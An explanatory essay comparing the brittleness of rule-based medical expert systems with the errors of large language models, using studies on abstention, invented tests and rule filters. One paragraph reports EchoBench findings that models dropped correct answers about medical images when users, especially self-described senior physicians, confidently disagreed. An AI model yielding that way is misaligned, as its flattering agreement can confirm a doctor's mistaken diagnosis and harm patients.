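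In Dazeley and Kang's 2004 test, the method gave warnings for 97.73 percent of errors, and needless warnings fell to 6.8 percent after 5,000 cases. The cases were random collections of attributes, and the simulated expert's rules were also random. These figures look better than those for the thyroid data, but Dazeley and Kang say the results cannot be compared directly.

Dazeley later tested a version in which the network makes its own classification and the program gives a warning if the rules disagree with it. On the thyroid data, the new method lost nearly all its advantage over the method of Compton and colleagues. It warned about 92.9 percent of errors, compared with 91.7 percent for theirs, and both gave needless warnings in about 15 percent of cases. The new method was slightly worse on the chess data and slightly better on tic-tac-toe.

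These averages do not show one weakness of the approach. The man with the raised hCG triggers the pregnancy rule and the referral rule, just like the women before him. Unless another rule responds to his sex, the network gets the same input for him as for them and cannot distinguish his case from theirs. Storing the range of values would flag his case.

*RM and RDM, a Preliminary Evaluation of Two Prudent RDR Techniques* (Maruatona, Vamplew and Dazeley, 2012) compared Rated MCRDR with a newer method that uses stored values, on three data sets, none of them medical. On 288 descriptions of cars, Rated MCRDR failed to warn of 52 errors, compared with 3 for the newer method. On a simple set of 146 plants, both methods warned of all four errors, and Rated MCRDR did so without any needless warnings. These data sets are too small to settle which method a laboratory should use.

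In *Online knowledge validation with prudence analysis in a document management application*, Dazeley, Park and Kang (2011) applied Rated MCRDR with human expertise, though to monitoring and classifying eHealth documents rather than to patients. In one condition, the person maintaining the system relied entirely on its warnings. The system performed surprisingly well, even when the warnings became much less accurate.

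### How many warnings are worth having?

Every method here can miss fewer errors if it gives more warnings. In Rated MCRDR, the user can adjust this balance with a single setting. Dazeley reports that, on the thyroid data, the system warned of just under 90 percent of errors when it flagged about 16 percent of cases, and 99.93 percent when it flagged just over half.

The last few errors take a lot of work to find. Rated MCRDR made about 180 errors per 10,000 thyroid cases. At the setting that caught 92.9 percent of them, it flagged about 1,700 cases and missed 13 errors. Flagging just over 5,000 cases would catch nearly all of those 13, but the pathologist would have to read at least 3,300 more reports, or about 250 for each additional error.

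More warnings may be worthwhile if the error they catch is an untreated cancer, but not if it is a slightly misleading comment on a harmless result. A single limit for the whole system treats both errors alike. It would make more sense to set the limit separately for each conclusion, with more warnings where a mistake would do the most harm.

The extra warnings could also cause alert fatigue, leading the pathologist to stop reading them properly. If he starts approving flagged reports without looking, the program adds unusual values that nobody has checked to the stored ranges. It will then give no warning for the next patient with the same values.

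### Use in laboratories

Ripple-down rules have long been used commercially. Richards reported in 2009 that LabWizard, a program from Pacific Knowledge Systems, had processed about 30 million patient reports. Fourteen laboratories had built about 100 knowledge bases with it, and an expert could add a rule in about a minute. These figures are good evidence that specialists can maintain such systems themselves, but they are not evidence about prudence warnings. According to Richards, both the program and a human expert reviewed a report before it reached the family doctor.

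In *To The Knowledge Frontier and Beyond*, a thesis from 2006, Dazeley (2023) claims that experts can confidently leave cases unchecked if the system gives no warning.

The thyroid figures give a rough estimate of what a laboratory would gain and risk by checking only the reports with warnings. Suppose a pathologist needs 30 seconds to read a report. Checking all 10,000 would take about 83 hours. Checking only the 1,740 with warnings would take 14.5 hours, plus another 4 to write the 240 corrections. The pathologist would save most of that time, but 40 wrong comments would go out unchecked. If they resembled the errors that Compton and colleagues examined, many would tell a doctor that slightly abnormal results were normal.

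## Do language models have the same fault?

A language model can comment on a raised calcium level even if no pathologist has written a rule for it, because the text it learned from covers the subject at length. It also has no fixed list of diagnoses, so it can name diseases that nobody listed for it in advance.

To write an answer, a language model calculates a probability for every word or part of a word in its vocabulary, adds one of the likely ones to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. The probabilities add up to 100 percent, as they do in a program that has to choose between disease A and disease B, so the model always has a next word to add, whether or not the question has an answer.

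Unlike the program with two diseases, a language model can write "these findings do not settle the diagnosis" without anyone adding an entry for it. But it does so only if training has made those words more likely than an ordinary answer. Much of its training text favours giving an answer, because exam questions and textbook cases nearly always have one.

The two kinds of system also differ in how people can repair them. If a rule in an expert system lacks an exception, a specialist can find the rule and add the exception. But a language model's knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, and nobody can point to the place where an exception is missing.

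### Would a model catch the pregnant man?

A language model would probably recognise that a man with a positive pregnancy test is not pregnant and may have a tumour. *Current and Evolving Biomarkers in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of testicular tumours, reports that hCG, the hormone the test detects, is raised in all patients with one type of these tumours and in 40 to 60 percent of those with another. Cancers of the liver, stomach and bladder can also produce it. Such texts give a model both the rule the expert system lacked, that men do not get pregnant, and another explanation for the test result. The model could also suggest that a clerk entered the wrong sex.

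Most of the other classic examples also look easy for a language model. Any account of cholera puts fluid replacement first, and a model is unlikely to diagnose a 1969 Chevrolet with measles. It would probably also rank endocarditis above lung cancer in a 17-year-old girl.

These are predictions, not test results. Some of the stories are so well known that a model might answer correctly mostly by recalling them, so a fair test would need new cases of the same kind.

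A language model would still accept the record of the 65-year-old whose age and weight a clerk had swapped. A disease that appeared after the model's training ended is also difficult. The model may output that the findings fit no known disease well, or it may name the most similar disease in its training data.

### Exam questions with the right answer removed

One way to measure how a program handles a disease it doesn't cover is to delete a disease from it and enter the same patients again. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test set, replacing the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them.

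Six models then answered the 68 questions in both forms, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Correct with the original options | Correct with "None of the other answers" | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 34 |
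| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 |

(The article's text and its table assign three of the drops to different models. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* agrees with the table.)

A program that can only choose from a closed list of diseases would have scored zero on the altered questions. All six models did much better, but each still chose a wrong treatment or diagnosis in at least 11 of the 68 cases. The two with the smallest drops were the "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues ran the test in March and April 2025, so all six models are now old, and the results for the reasoning models suggest that newer models would do better.

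Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns and are more brittle than their usual scores suggest. That may be right, but the study did not compare the models with people. "None of the other answers" is an awkward option for people too, because choosing it means being confident that every other option is wrong.

The test also made the models choose from a closed list. In one question the deleted answer was "Reassurance", which a model answering in its own words could have written. So the result is most relevant to software that makes a model choose from a fixed list, such as a list of diagnosis codes, because that software restores a restriction that language models otherwise lack.

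### Missing information and the option to abstain

In Bedi's test the question still had an answer, even though it was not on the list. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, made the answer itself uncertain. They built a benchmark called MedAbstain from MedQA and a second set of clinical questions, with four versions of each question:

- the original question
- the original question with an added option to abstain
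- the question with essential details removed
- the question with essential details removed and an option to abstain

GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. Human reviewers checked a sample of the shortened questions and judged that abstaining was medically appropriate in 77.55 percent of them.

When a model abstained on these questions, the reviewers agreed in 71.43 percent of cases, but it abstained in only 13.16 percent of the cases where they thought it should. These percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention. The model would then have abstained on seven questions, five of them correctly, and answered 33 on which it should have abstained. If the sample was that small, the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between them is too large to be an accident.

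Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty, using a method called conformal prediction. In its simpler form it works like this:

1. Set aside 30 percent of the questions. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1.
2. Find the value q that about 90 percent of these scores do not exceed.
3. For each new question, keep every option for which 1 minus its probability is at most q.

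Suppose q is 0.8 and the model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Their scores are 0.4, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95, so only the first two options, which score below q, stay in the set. A larger set means more uncertainty. For questions like those set aside, the set contains the correct answer at least about 90 percent of the time. The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of questions, so it is weakest for unusual patients, who most need a warning.

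Adding the option to abstain generally increased the models' uncertainty far more than removing essential details did. Part of this may be because the extra option can itself enter the set. But a doctor would expect the missing details to matter most. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. The Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their "thinking" mode switched on.

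The test covers models up to about GPT-4.1. It leaves out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release the probabilities the method needs.

Doctors seem to use abstention differently from language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models judged answers to clinical questions and could abstain when unsure. The physicians abstained more often as the questions got harder. Not all the models did, though GPT-5 Nano's abstention rate never fell as difficulty rose. According to the study, a wrong but definite label gives nobody a reason to send the case to a physician, and frequent abstention is useless unless raters abstain on the cases they are likely to get wrong, which is the same problem prudence warnings have.

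### Invented diseases and tests

Language models compare worst with MYCIN when they are given a false premise. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives examples such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

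Six models gave 5,400 answers to the cases under three conditions. An answer counted as a failure if it elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what the test result meant. Failure rates ranged from 50 to 82 percent. A prompt that warned the models about false information reduced the average from 66 to 44 percent, and GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the models to choose only the most likely words made no significant difference.

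MYCIN would not have accepted the invented test "serum neurostatin", because the name was not on its list. For the same reason, it would not have accepted a genuine test introduced after it was built. A language model accepts both names, which is useful for the new test but harmful for the invented one.

Newer models have not clearly improved on this. In a similar test, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4o. But a single warning prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67 percent, which suggests that the model could often recognise the invention but did not do so unless told to look for one. A warning might also make a model treat a genuine but rare test as suspect, so a hospital planning to use one should also try it on cases without inventions.

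Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026. The newest model was Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. In 45 of the questions, the researchers included something that does not exist, such as a brace system or treatment protocol.

Almost 90 percent of the 500 answers contained something unsupported, but this was usually a reference that the researchers could not verify. Only 13 percent contained an error that, by Allaf and Ozcan's definition, could change a patient's treatment. These serious errors occurred in 60 of 225 answers to questions with an invented element (26.7 percent) and in 5 of 275 answers to questions without one (1.8 percent).

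The scoring partly explains the difference, because an answer could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question had an invented element. Even so, a false premise harmed answers nearly as much when it looked like a detail in an ordinary clinical question (24.8 percent) as when it was the subject of the question (29.0 percent).

The five models also tended to make serious errors on the same questions. This supports the concern that a traffic light based on other models' ratings may show green for a wrong answer, although the scoring probably explains some of the overlap.

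A false premise can also enter through the text that a model learns from or looks up. Researchers published information about bixonimania, an invented condition of sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots then told users they might have it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the information as obviously wrong. A specialist entering diseases into a knowledge base by hand would have included bixonimania only if they believed it was real.

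The wording of a false claim also seems to matter. In a study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mount Sinai researchers tested models on real discharge summaries with an invented recommendation added, and on health myths from social media. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that professional, clinical language misled the models most. His article puts the study at 20 models and over 3 million queries, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

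Language models have a related weakness that rule-based systems lack. They can abandon a correct answer because a user disagrees, whereas MYCIN would not change its conclusion even if a senior doctor objected. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which users confidently contradicted correct answers about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up its correct answer in 45.98 percent of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59.15 percent. The contradictions were most effective when the user claimed to be a senior physician. If a doctor uses such a model to check a mistaken diagnosis, it may therefore confirm the mistake.

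### How realistic are the invented cases?

Doctors rarely order tests that do not exist. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such experiments, classes the experiment with 300 invented details as unlike real conditions because the misinformation was intentional. Allaf and Ozcan call their own questions a stress test and say the rates do not show how often models invent things in ordinary use.

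Models may invent very little when they receive complete and correct information. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) examined 135 letters that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote asking insurers to approve a treatment. It found no invented drugs, doses, results or trials, although the researchers reviewed only five letters in detail by hand. Each letter came from a scenario that supplied the facts, so the models had few gaps to fill.

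The objection is weaker for false premises that arise by accident. A misheard drug name, a result copied into the wrong patient's file or an earlier doctor's wrong diagnosis would also look like an established fact in the record. Hospitals have more reason to care how often models accept these errors than how they respond to "serum neurostatin", but the tests with invented terms give only indirect evidence of this.

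### Combining rules with a language model

Unlike rules, which accept only specified inputs, a language model can respond to inputs that nobody listed. Builders can combine the two in several ways, but each combination fixes only some of their weaknesses.

| Combination | Gap it could close | Error that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model drafts rules and a specialist approves them | Exceptions and conditions that the builders never thought of | A plausible but wrong rule that the specialist approves |
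| The model decides whether a set of rules suits the patient | A question that does not apply, such as the car with measles | An unusual patient who looks ordinary |
| The model reads the notes and the rules draw the conclusions | Facts that the doctor mentions only in ordinary sentences | A fact that the model misreads or invents |
| The rules draw the conclusions and the model explains them | The missing reasons behind a rule | A convincing explanation of a wrong conclusion |
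| The model answers and fixed rules check the answer | Invented codes or numbers, and impossible combinations | A false statement made up of valid parts |

Using a language model to draft rules would address a weakness of the ONCOCIN checker, which could only combine conditions that some rule already used. Given the toy pregnancy rule, a language model would very likely suggest a condition on the patient's sex. It could also suggest a dose where the checker had left a blank, but this would carry the same risk as a specialist's guess.

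A model that read the notes would probably identify who is pregnant in the request that says "tired, wife pregnant". But the rules would then depend on what the model extracts.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested this step by having models released in 2026 read outpatient prescriptions from India. False entries made up 8.91 percent of all entries for GPT-5.6, 14.75 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.38 percent for Claude Opus 5. Between a quarter and a third of these false entries concerned medication. The models more often added an invented active ingredient to a real drug than invented a whole drug. An interaction rule given such an entry could work correctly and still warn about a substance the patient does not take.

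The opposite arrangement, in which fixed rules check what a model writes, is easier to test. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system in which a model writes a three-sentence summary of a patient's measurements. A filter rejects any summary containing a number that does not come from the data supplied to the model. The design paper says this filter "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation".

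Suppose a patient's potassium has risen from 5.1 to 5.9, which is dangerous. The filter would reject a summary that gives the value as 4.9 but accept "potassium has improved from 5.1 to 5.9", because both numbers are in the data.

Lists of medical codes have the same limitation. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to discharge summaries. Checking the codes against the vocabulary would remove any that do not exist, but it would miss a real code for the wrong disease, which is another form of plausible wrong answer.

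A check against medical facts can go further. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises work by Alber and colleagues, who added misinformation to a model's training data and then filtered its answers using a knowledge graph, a database of medical relationships. The filter caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and 81.3 percent of what it flagged was harmful. For every 100 harmful items, it would therefore miss about 8 and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones.

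These are good figures, but a graph has gaps too. If a filter rejects every claim that the graph does not support, it makes the closed-world assumption again and will reject a correct statement about a new drug. If it lets unknown claims through, it cannot catch errors where the graph has no data. The builders could have it mark such claims as unchecked, so the doctor would at least know which parts of an answer nobody has verified.

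### Fewer errors, or harder ones to see?

One view is that broad knowledge largely removes brittleness. A language model can usually produce something sensible about a patient, and the absurd mistakes in the classic stories have become unlikely. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that 21 models tested on 29 cases from a medical manual were highly accurate at the final diagnosis. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* lists GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and two Gemini 3.0 models among the models tested.

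However, the same models did worse when they had to list the diseases that were still possible, which is the kind of answer MYCIN gave Fred Smith's doctor.

The opposing view is that the remaining errors are harder to notice. *Do No Harm?* (2026) argues that clinical vocabulary and coherent logic make false statements from medical models look plausible, especially to people without expertise. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* compared four chatbots on only ten cases and found that several chatbots gave persuasive explanations for wrong diagnoses. The trials that gave doctors ChatGPT output with planted errors also suggest that readers miss some of the errors, even after training.

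*Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* gives a good example. GPT-5 repeatedly recommended 4 milligrams of zoledronic acid, a drug that protects the bones, every six months for three years. Doctors use this schedule for osteoporosis. Cancer patients typically get the drug every 3 to 12 weeks, generally for no more than two years. Three of the four experts marked the advice as incorrect, and one classed it as a hallucination.

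In a rule-based system, this would be a missing exception, which a specialist could at least add. GPT-5's advice names a real drug at a real dose, so a doctor who does not treat cancer would have little reason to question it.

Both views can be right, because the harm depends on how many errors a system makes and how many of them doctors catch. Suppose an expert system gives 100 wrong answers and doctors catch 80, while a language model gives 30 wrong answers to the same questions and doctors catch 10. Either way, 20 errors reach patients. The language model is safer if doctors catch more than 10 of its errors and less safe if they catch fewer, so counting wrong answers alone doesn't show which system is safer.
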